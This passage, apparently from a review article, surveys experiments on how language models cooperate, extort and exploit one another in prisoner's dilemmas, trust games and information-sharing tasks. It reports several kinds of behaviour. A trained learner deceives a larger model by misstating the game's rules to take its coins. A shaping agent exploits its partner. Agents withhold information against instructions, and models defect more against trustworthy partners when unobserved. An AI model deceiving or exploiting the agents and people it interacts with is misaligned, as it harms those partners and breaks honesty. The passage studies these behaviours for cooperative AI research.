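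An agent can give way to an extorter without holding a false belief, because cooperation is the best response if the extorter's strategy really is fixed. If the agent is making a mistake, it is treating the strategy as fixed when it could still change. Lu and colleagues note that an agent aware of this possibility could in principle punish the extorter until it offered better terms. Cooperation that comes from mutual extortion is therefore poor evidence that the agents have learned how exploitable their partners are, since they may have learned only that giving way earns more reward.

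Weis and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. They show that if PPI agents each come to predict the course of play perfectly, the outcome is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium, which doesn't require beliefs about untried moves to be correct. Two agents could therefore cooperate only because each wrongly expects defection to be disastrous, and their cooperation could end if one agent's belief changed, even if its partner stayed the same. In practice, PPI agents sometimes make unlikely moves and their networks keep learning from all earlier games, so they have some evidence about how partners respond to defection. But some of it comes from earlier versions of those partners, which may have responded differently.

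What happens if one side stops adapting depends on what it stops doing. The frozen agent in the second stage of Weis and colleagues' experiment no longer updated its parameters but still adapted within each game, and the result was that its partner learned to extort it. Many language models are in a similar position in use, since their parameters stay fixed while they respond to what happens in a conversation. A partner that could train against such a model for long enough might learn to exploit it in the same way. (Some of the experiments described later apply shaping to language models directly.)

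An agent that stops responding altogether can have the advantage, if it stops while it is an extorter. Take the extorter with k = 2 and the standard payoffs again. Suppose that two agents that keep adapting reach full cooperation, and that an adapting agent learns to cooperate in every round with a fixed extorter. The average payoffs per round are then:

| | Partner keeps adapting | Partner commits to extortion |
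|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps adapting** | 3 each | agent 2.25, partner 3.5 |
| **Agent commits to extortion** | agent 3.5, partner 2.25 | 1 each |

These payoffs form a game of Chicken, in which each side does best if it commits to extortion and the other gives way, and both do worst if both commit. In Clifton and Riché's terms, two adapting agents are not a learning equilibrium, because either principal could gain by deploying a fixed extorter instead. If each principal overestimates how exploitable the other's agent is, by expecting it to be adaptive, both will commit to extortion and their agents will end up defecting against each other.

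Committing to tit-for-tat avoids this. An adapting partner that learns its best response will cooperate, and both earn 3. A fixed extorter gets only 1 from tit-for-tat, so its principal has a reason to change it. But tit-for-tat also gets only 1 for as long as the extorter stays fixed, when it could have had 2.25 by giving way. Whether refusing is worth that loss depends on how likely the extorter is to change. (The experiments with people described later show how human players deal with the same choice.)

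## Tests of language models without added training

The agents in the simulations either trained on the games they played or followed rules designed for those games. A general-purpose language model usually has neither advantage. Researchers describe the prisoner's dilemma to it in words, show it the moves so far and ask for its next move. Models often defect, or fail to return to cooperation after a defection. Most of the evidence points to causes other than overestimating how exploitable a partner is, though few of the tests can separate the causes cleanly.

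### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each, which anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to follow requests. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the prompt, the researchers gave the standard payoffs, told the model the game would last exactly 30 rounds and asked it to get the highest total score.

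Each model played 50 games against each of four fixed strategies, which Jung and colleagues adapted from an experiment with human players. Each strategy cooperates with a set probability that depends on the previous round. The two extorters open by defecting and never cooperate right after the other player defects. Their probabilities imply that one gains 3 times as much over mutual defection as its partner does, and the other 1.5 times as much. The two generous strategies open by cooperating, always cooperate after the other player cooperates, and still cooperate after between 8% and 36% of defections.

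From these probabilities one can work out what simple players would earn on average over 30 rounds:

| Partner | Player always cooperates | Player always defects | Player uses tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extorter | 55 | 30 | 33 |
| Mild extorter | 73 | 30 | 40 |
| Mildly generous | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Strongly generous | 90 | 69 | 90 |

SODE scores each model on two measures. Regime discrimination is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates with generous partners minus the share in which it cooperates with extorters. The conditional cooperation drop is how often the model cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation minus how often it cooperates after a round in which only the partner defected. A player that treats every partner and every outcome alike scores 0 on both. Tit-for-tat would score about 0.89 on the first and 1 on the second.

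| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The instruction-tuned models barely distinguished extorters from generous partners. Llama even cooperated more with extorters, and it cooperated more after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and warn that it leaves a model open to exploitation.

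Two of the three reasoning models adjusted to their partners, but the three as a group ended close to mutual defection with the extorters, at about 1 point a round. Jung and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination. Tit-for-tat also ends close to mutual defection with extorters, as the first table shows, so a high discrimination score partly reflects resistance to extortion.

Defecting against these extorters is weak evidence that a model overestimates how exploitable they are, because they defect first. The generous partners are a better test, because a model that defects against them earns fewer points than it would by cooperating.

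### Reasoning about one round at a time

Jung and colleagues print two extracts from Qwen3-8B's reasoning that end in defection. In the extract from round 3, p is the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating would earn 3p on average and defecting would earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger for any p, so the model chose to defect. In the extract from round 14, the model estimated p at one half from the moves so far, compared 1.5 points for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and also chose to defect.

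The arithmetic is correct and requires no false belief about the partner, since an agent that considers only the current round defects against everyone. But the calculation leaves out every later round, even though the goal in the prompt was the highest total.

If the same lines were a plan for the rest of the game, p would be the partner's chance of cooperating in every later round, whatever the model did. Downing started with the same assumption in Axelrod's tournament, and that assumption overestimates how exploitable a reciprocating partner is. Jung and colleagues describe the extracts both as short-sighted and as treating the partner as a fixed random player. The extracts fit either description, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the move.

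To test whether the horizon was the cause, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best strategy for a single round may not give the highest total score. Qwen3-8B's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It now kept cooperating with generous partners, while its cooperation with extorters still collapsed. Its conditional cooperation drop hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.91.

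SODE's summary table makes the effect look larger than this. It gives reasoning models a baseline score of 0.29 and a score of 0.80 with the reminder, but 0.29 is the average of three models, and 0.80 appears to come from Qwen3-8B alone. The same mismatch makes the reminder seem to lower the score of instruction-tuned models slightly, from −0.03 to −0.10, although Llama's own score rose from −0.12 to −0.10.

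The reminder doesn't explicitly describe the partner, so its success suggests that a short horizon caused at least some of the defections. But warning that short-term gains may lead to lost points later also hints that partners retaliate, so the reminder could have changed the model's beliefs about its partner as well as its horizon. The result also comes from only one reasoning model, the one that already distinguished its partners best.

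### Signs of exploitation in SODE

Two further experiments in SODE bear on whom a model chooses to exploit. In one, five copies of a model played ten-round games in pairs without knowing which copy they faced. In some groups, a prompt told two of the five to keep cooperating and to answer defections with only mild, temporary punishment. These forgiving players raised cooperation among the other three by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for DeepSeek, but lowered it by roughly 12 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma.

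One would expect a decline if the ordinary players took advantage of the forgiving ones. However, Llama and Gemma hardly adapted to their partners in the 30-round games, so they may not have been exploiting any particular partner.

In the other experiment, models played single rounds against strangers, each of whom had a public score from −5 to +5 summarizing their recent moves. The prompt said that the model's move would either go on its public record or stay private. Reasoning models generally cooperated more with strangers who had better scores. When their moves were private, though, they sometimes defected more against a partner with a score of +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues think this may reflect a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when the model's reputation is not at stake.

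This is weak evidence, because the trials included only about 45 private rounds at each score and because defection earns more against any partner in a single round (a later section covers more recent models that defect in such games). The pattern is still worth following up, since an agent looking for exploitable partners would behave this way.

### How longer histories affect cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) studied much longer games, of up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played each other. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and asked the model to maximize its long-run payoff, so it already contained something like SODE's reminder.

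Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four games and report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. The size of the decline varied greatly. In a trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 93% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 7% when it saw 80. Mistral-7B's decline in the same game, from 38% to 35%, is also one of the 18.

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round as long as they could see at least one past round. Only two cooperated less as the history grew:

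| Past rounds shown | GPT-OSS-20B cooperates | Mistral-7B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 5 | 36% | 94% |
| 20 | 17% | 94% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% |

The five steady models provide little evidence about how a long memory affects cooperation after a defection, because their copies never defected and so had none to remember. When players had no history and so could not respond to each other, cooperation ranged from 3% for Gemma-3-12B to 82% for Mistral-7B.

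Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation by counting words in the models' written reasoning. As the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, words associated with cooperation became 57% rarer in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, and words associated with risk and betrayal became slightly rarer too. By this measure, the model wrote less about mutual benefit without expressing more suspicion. The measure is crude, though, because the list of cooperative words includes "optimal" and "beneficial", which a model could just as easily use to justify defection.

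In extracts from its reasoning in the trust game, Gemma-3-12B switched to cooperation to break a pattern of defection when it could see two past rounds. When it could see 80, at round 256, it noted that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too for a steady 4 points. The second response resembles that of the pessimistic agent in a deadlock, which underestimates its partner's willingness to cooperate. Here the partner was a copy of the same model.

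The content of the history mattered as well as its length. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu and colleagues replaced all but the last two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This result helps identify the cause, but replacing the history would be a risky remedy, because a false record of cooperation would also hide a partner's exploitation.

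Liu and colleagues also asked the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. They conclude that explicit reasoning often makes the decline in cooperation worse. But in a public goods game, where each player can keep a point or put it into a shared pool, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

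Some of the figures without reasoning also look suspicious. Gemma-3-12B never contributed when it saw two or five past rounds, but contributed 79% of the time when it saw three. With reasoning, it contributed 71% of the time when it saw three. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, so the three-round runs reported as having no reasoning may have included it by mistake.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds then rose from 85% to 100%. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its partner, which would make it easy to exploit.

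### Ten rounds with a known or unknown end

Games between copies that cooperate from the start never show what a model would do after exploiting its partner. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by telling five larger models the outcome of the previous round and asking for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. They used the standard payoffs and called the moves L and R so that the prompt would not resemble the textbook game.

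All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. In the opening round, four always cooperated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. They differed most after a round in which only the model itself had defected:

| Model | Times it cooperated after exploiting its partner (out of 50) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

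A probing agent is in the same position after its first defection. GPT-4o and Gemini would keep defecting. They might expect the partner to keep cooperating, or they might expect retaliation and prefer 1 point to 0. Defection earns more in the next round either way, so the move doesn't show which response a model expects.

The answers also show how exploitable the models are. Claude defected after its partner had exploited it, but cooperated after mutual defection. Against a permanent defector, it would therefore alternate between cooperating and defecting, as win-stay, lose-shift does, and average 0.5 points per round while the defector averaged 3. Claude may be harder to exploit than this suggests, because when the prompt showed two past rounds, it defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated in the last round.

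Pal and colleagues then had the models play each other for ten rounds, in all 15 pairings, including each model with itself. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, every model except GPT-5 still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each of its games.

The four models that cooperated to the end passed up a safe gain from defecting in the last round. So they were not simply maximizing their points, which makes their cooperation in earlier rounds weak evidence that they predicted retaliation correctly. GPT-5's play is consistent with a correct prediction, since an agent that thought its partner was easy to exploit would have defected from the start.

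This cooperative behavior depended heavily on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximize their own points in the test with one past round, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost every time. The sentence did not change the payoffs or describe the partner, so a new belief about the partner probably does not explain the switch. The sentence also did not mention later rounds, so the models may have read it as a request to win as many points as possible immediately.

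### Failing to help when helping is free

In every game so far, a model might gain something by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this motive. Ten agents, all copies of one model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could send a piece to another at no cost and still keep it. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. An agent's earnings depended only on the tasks it completed, so withholding information earned it nothing.

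A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each finished task. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while o3-mini, the weaker of the two models, completed 50% as many. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the language models, at 79%.

Agents could fail because they withheld information or because they handled their own tasks badly. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sends all the requests, any remaining shortfall should come mainly from agents that don't answer them. When it answers all the requests, the shortfall should come from agents that don't ask for what they need or don't submit finished tasks.

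| Model | No automation | System sends requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did well once they no longer had to answer requests, so their main problem appears to be that they did not share. The result for o3-mini is puzzling because it answered about 95% of requests when nothing was automated, yet its performance fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent the requests. The automatic requests must have changed its behavior, so this condition doesn't simply expose an existing tendency to withhold.

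Yadav and colleagues also read the private reasoning that agents wrote before acting, and conclude that the weaker performers often withheld information deliberately. The agents had nothing to gain from exploiting a partner, so overestimating the partner's exploitability would not have given them a payoff reason to withhold. They may have treated the task as a competition despite their instructions. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma could be doing the same, so defection alone doesn't show that it misjudged its partner.

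### How to test for a false belief

A more direct test would be to ask the model to predict its partner's response before choosing a move. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and both players have cooperated so far. The researcher asks how likely the partner is to cooperate next round if the model cooperates now, and how likely if the model defects now. The correct answers are 100% and 0%.

Suppose the model answers 100% and 60%, and assumes these figures will hold for the rest of a long game. By those figures, cooperating would earn it 3 points a round and defecting would earn it 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. If it defects for that reason, it has overestimated its partner's exploitability and will earn only 1 point a round after the first. Even a forecast of just over one third would give it a reason to defect every other round, as with the generous trader in the parcel example.

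The forecast and the move together say more than either does alone:

| Forecast of cooperation after a defection | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Consistent with planning ahead | Short horizon or a different goal |
| Much too high | Cooperates despite a false belief | Consistent with overestimated exploitability |

A model that cooperates despite a false belief would look safe in an ordinary test, but it might start to exploit its partners if it were later prompted to maximize its points.

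Changes to the prompt could confirm the cause. Researchers could tell the model its partner's true strategy, as suggested at the start. They could also ask for its forecast again after giving it SODE's reminder about the total score. If the model cooperates more but its forecast stays the same, the reminder probably worked by getting the model to plan further ahead.

The researchers would have to score the forecasts over many partners. If 60% of a model's possible partners are pushovers and the rest play tit-for-tat, a 60% forecast that the partner will cooperate after a defection is reasonable, even if this partner retaliates. The model would need to know the mix of partners or have enough experience to estimate it. SODE's partners would suit such a test because they cooperate with fixed probabilities. After mutual cooperation, for example, the more generous partner responds to a defection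 by cooperating 18% of the time. But SODE's prompts don't ask for a forecast.

Asking a model for a forecast may itself prompt it to think further ahead. Researchers can avoid this by giving two copies of the model the same history, then asking one for a forecast and the other for a move. Showing that the forecast guides the move is harder. One check would be to alter the history and see whether the forecast and the move change together.

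The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues more broadly for testing individual properties of this kind, including how well an agent predicts others' responses and what it assumes about agents it doesn't know. The article argues that prisoner's dilemma experiments with current models are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The game is probably familiar from training data, small changes in wording can alter the result, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The article also warns that a model may cooperate only because it isn't yet good at pursuing its own goals. The studies described here share that limitation, since even GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and much more capable models have appeared since.

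Forecasts would not remove all of these problems, because a model that recognizes tit-for-tat could recite the correct response without being able to predict an unfamiliar partner. The test should therefore include less familiar strategies, such as a partner that tolerates three defections and then retaliates for five rounds. It should also put the same payoffs in an ordinary setting, such as two firms deciding whether to share data, to check whether the forecasts stay accurate outside the textbook game.

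## Experiments that change how language models cooperate

Researchers have tried to change how language models play social dilemmas either by training the models on the games or by changing only the rules. Training can produce exploiters as well as cooperators, depending on what it rewards and which partners the model plays with.

### Training a small model to steer its partner

Model-free opponent shaping treats a partner's whole course of learning as one long game. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted it to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, which gave each move as a single letter. Their prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5.

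A shaping agent has to track both the last round and how its partner has changed over many games. An earlier method stored the partner's changes in a type of network memory that language models lack, so Garcia Segura and colleagues put both kinds of information in the prompt. The shaper received the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Its partner, a naive learner built on the same model, received only the last round's moves. The partner updated its parameters after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after 100, using its total reward from all of them, which included whatever it had gained from changes in its partner.

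Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, each scoring 1 point a round. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner averaged 0.10. These scores imply that the partner cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected in about 97% of them. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation rate sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally let it fall slowly.

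Extortion can't achieve this much, because an extorter has to leave its partner better off than under mutual defection. Here the partner could have gained about 0.9 points a round by always defecting. It probably didn't discover this because it had almost stopped trying defection. The researchers measured these scores after training had ended, so a partner that kept exploring might still have learned to defect.

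When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game, the two still ended up defecting against each other, so the longer record alone does not explain the result. Shapers also exploited partners that started with about a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of cooperating, though they first had to encourage the less cooperative ones for longer.

Both sides gained in a different game, the stag hunt. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 points each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare and earned 1 point each. Every pair that included a shaper hunted stag, and both players averaged 3.96 points.

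In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides gained only when the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Every run then reached mutual cooperation, and the partner averaged 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the partner defects, because the sum removes the shaper's reason to retaliate. When the partner defects, the shaper earns 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting under the sum, but 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting under the raised reward.

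Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their shapers only against naive learners, which were exploitable. A shaper trained this way would have little reason to expect a partner to resist, so it might badly overestimate how exploitable a reciprocator is.

### How ordinary training removes cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own points. Every game lasted ten rounds, and there were three games:

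- The repeated prisoner's dilemma had the standard payoffs, with the moves renamed A and B.
- In a splitting game, two players claim shares of hats, books and balls. Each item's value to each player is public and changes every round. If the claims exceed the supply, the players receive items in proportion to their claims.
- In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their claims.

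Cooperating in Trust-and-Split means telling the truth and letting the winner of each round take all the coins. The winner then gets 100 points and the other player nothing, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the other player, so each averages 27.5.

Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with higher payoffs than mutual defection brings, but lost that advantage during training. In the splitting game, they learned to claim as much as possible of everything. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. So the language models' cooperative habits from earlier training did not prevent the drift toward defection seen in much simpler learners.

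### Training a language model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then added advantage alignment, the learning rule that favors helping a partner after the agent has done well and harming it after the agent has done badly. They also ran groups of games with identical random draws and compared each agent's result with the average result of the others in its group, to separate skill from luck. Finally, they had the agent play half its games against earlier versions of itself.

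Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 2.96 points a round against itself in the prisoner's dilemma with all three changes, and 1.0 without the advantage alignment term. The other two changes mattered more in the harder games. Removing the earlier versions as partners lowered the average score in the splitting game from 111 to 83, about what greedy players get. Removing the correction for luck lowered the average in Trust-and-Split from 41 to 27.

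The next table shows average points per round against different partners. In the splitting game, the cooperators and defectors followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' points, and the defectors were models trained on their own points.

| Pairing | Splitting game | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two advantage alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
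| Advantage alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Two cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Defectors gained very little from the trained agents compared with what they gained from unconditional cooperators. But the trained agents also exploited the unconditional cooperators. In the splitting game, an agent that did this gained about 6 points compared with full cooperation, while its partner lost about 25. The training was therefore only a partial success at getting agents to cooperate with willing partners.

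Instructions alone did not produce the same result. When the researchers told the untrained model exactly how to play tit-for-tat in each game, it followed the strategy fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

The training was also unreliable. In each of the two harder games, about two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs ended in malformed output. The strength of the extra term also has to be set carefully, because the term multiplies the agent's past advantages by its partner's current one. If it is too strong, an agent can raise it by doing badly itself.

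### Partners trained to exploit

For a harder test, Piche and colleagues held one player fixed in Trust-and-Split and trained the other to earn as many points as it could. This setup resembles Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments with a fixed teacher and a selfish learner.

The first fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The learner, Qwen-2.5-7B, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its methods was to misstate the rules. When the learner held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, a learner found a similar trick after about 150 steps. In both cases the learner correctly judged its partner to be exploitable.

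When the fixed player was an agent trained with advantage alignment, the learner failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. This result is an average over eight runs, but the learner and its opponent came from the same base model. A learner with more training or a different method might still find a way to exploit the agent.

Piche and colleagues also include sample games in which a trained agent answers a greedy claim with one of its own and cooperates again after its partner does. They did not measure how often or how quickly cooperation recovers.

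### Six models under different rules

A platform that hosts other people's agents usually can't retrain them, but it can change the rules they interact under. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several such rules using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. Every combination of models played each game three times under most of the rules, and the models made over 50,000 decisions in all.

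One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, and whoever named it also takes 2 points from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

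The models played each game once without any added rule, and then under these four:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round and see their partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows the records of those partners' past partners, and so on.
- **Mediator:** Players can let a third party choose their move. Everyone knows in advance what it will do.
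- **Contract:** Players agree to binding payments that depend on their moves.

In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to this scale.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
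| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without any added rule, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game. This defection shows that the cooperation in the other rows came from the rules, not from a general willingness to cooperate. It doesn't show that the models misjudged their partners, since they played only a single round.

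Contracts had the highest average, but repetition did better in the trust game and nearly as well in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts and mediators averaged higher than repetition mainly because of the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round even when they would meet the same partner again.

Theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation with contracts or mediators, and also with repetition or the fuller form of reputation if further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them, so none of them guarantees cooperation.

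### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

An example with the payoffs from CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma shows why changing partners makes cooperation harder. Suppose some partners reciprocate, the rest always defect, and there is an 80% chance of another round.

If the agent keeps the same partner, it can cooperate until the partner defects. This strategy earns an average of 10 points with a reciprocator and 4 with a defector, while always defecting earns 7 and 5. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if more than 25% of partners reciprocate.

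Now suppose the agent gets a new partner every round, and reciprocators defect against anyone whose record shows a defection. The agent can no longer punish a defector without adding a defection to its own record. If it cooperates with everyone, it earns 2 points from each reciprocator and nothing from the others. This earns more than constant defection only if more than 62.5% of partners reciprocate.

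The models cooperated less when given fuller records, even though fuller records should solve the problem. If a reciprocator can see that the agent defected only against a known defector, it can excuse the defection, and the threshold falls back to 25%. The models evidently didn't use the extra information this way.

Under reputation, the models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all but the Gemini models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, which gave many players bad records from the start.

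A test in the prisoner's dilemma suggests that the prospect of retaliation had little influence on the models. Lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% should have made cooperation less attractive, but under the simpler form of reputation the average payoff rose from 1.32 to 1.54. In their written reasoning under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more than under the other rules. This looks more like doubt that partners will cooperate at all than an overestimate of how exploitable they are.

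### What contracts and mediators leave to judge

Under repetition and reputation, an agent has to predict how its partners will respond to its moves. A contract can make that prediction unnecessary. Suppose that in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma each player must pay the other 2 points whenever the other cooperates. The agent's payoffs, including these payments, become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
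|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns the agent 1 point more than defecting, whatever its partner does. The agent therefore has no reason to defect, even if it overestimates how exploitable its partner is.

A public mediator can achieve almost the same effect. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, the agent earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner chooses its own move, the mediator defects for the agent, which gives the same result as defecting directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

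In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde proposes that the ranking is explained by "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and use that to make a good decision. He cautions that the experiment tested particular versions of each rule. For instance, reputation might do better if agents could first agree on how to interpret a bad record.

Using a mediator or contract shifts some of the difficulty to designing it. In CoopEval, each model proposed one, and the players voted on which to use. For most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so one good designer in a group was often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, as did 94% in the public goods game. The trust game was harder, and only Claude succeeded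 in more than about two-thirds of its attempts.

In the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, no mediator can make delegating the best choice regardless of what the other player does, so the agent still has to predict whether its partner will delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better overall.

An agent can also misjudge a contract. Contract payments only move points between players, so one player's gain from them is another's loss. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. These averages varied widely between the three repetitions, but they suggest that one player can use a contract to exploit another.

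### Selection for individual payoff

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. All six models began with equal shares of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models that scored above average became more common.

In this simulation, the average score without an added rule fell from 7% to 2% as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, disappeared. The score rose from 59% to 99% with repetition and reached almost 100% with mediators or contracts. The researchers did not run the simulation for reputation, because partners change and there is therefore no separate score for each pairing of models.

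The result for repetition seems to contradict Piche and colleagues, who found that training for individual payoff destroyed cooperation in a repeated game. The results probably differ because selection can only choose among existing models. Several of the six already reciprocated, and they did well once they mostly met each other. Training changes how a model responds, so it can produce new exploiters and weaken reciprocity. Nachbar's criticism of Axelrod's simulation, that a restricted set of strategies favored cooperation, also applies to selection among these six models.

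Selection raised the average partly by removing models that failed to cooperate. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, Gemini with reasoning earned the full 5 points against the final population, while GPT-4o would have earned 2.9 and Qwen 2.7. The 99% figure therefore doesn't measure how well six different models would cooperate with each other.

### Enforcement, trust and observation

CoopEval's software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, so agents couldn't break contracts and mediators couldn't depart from their plans. Outside the experiment, someone has to enforce the contract, and the agents need something to pay each other with. A mediator needs enough control to make the moves delegated to it, and the agents have to trust it to follow its published plan.

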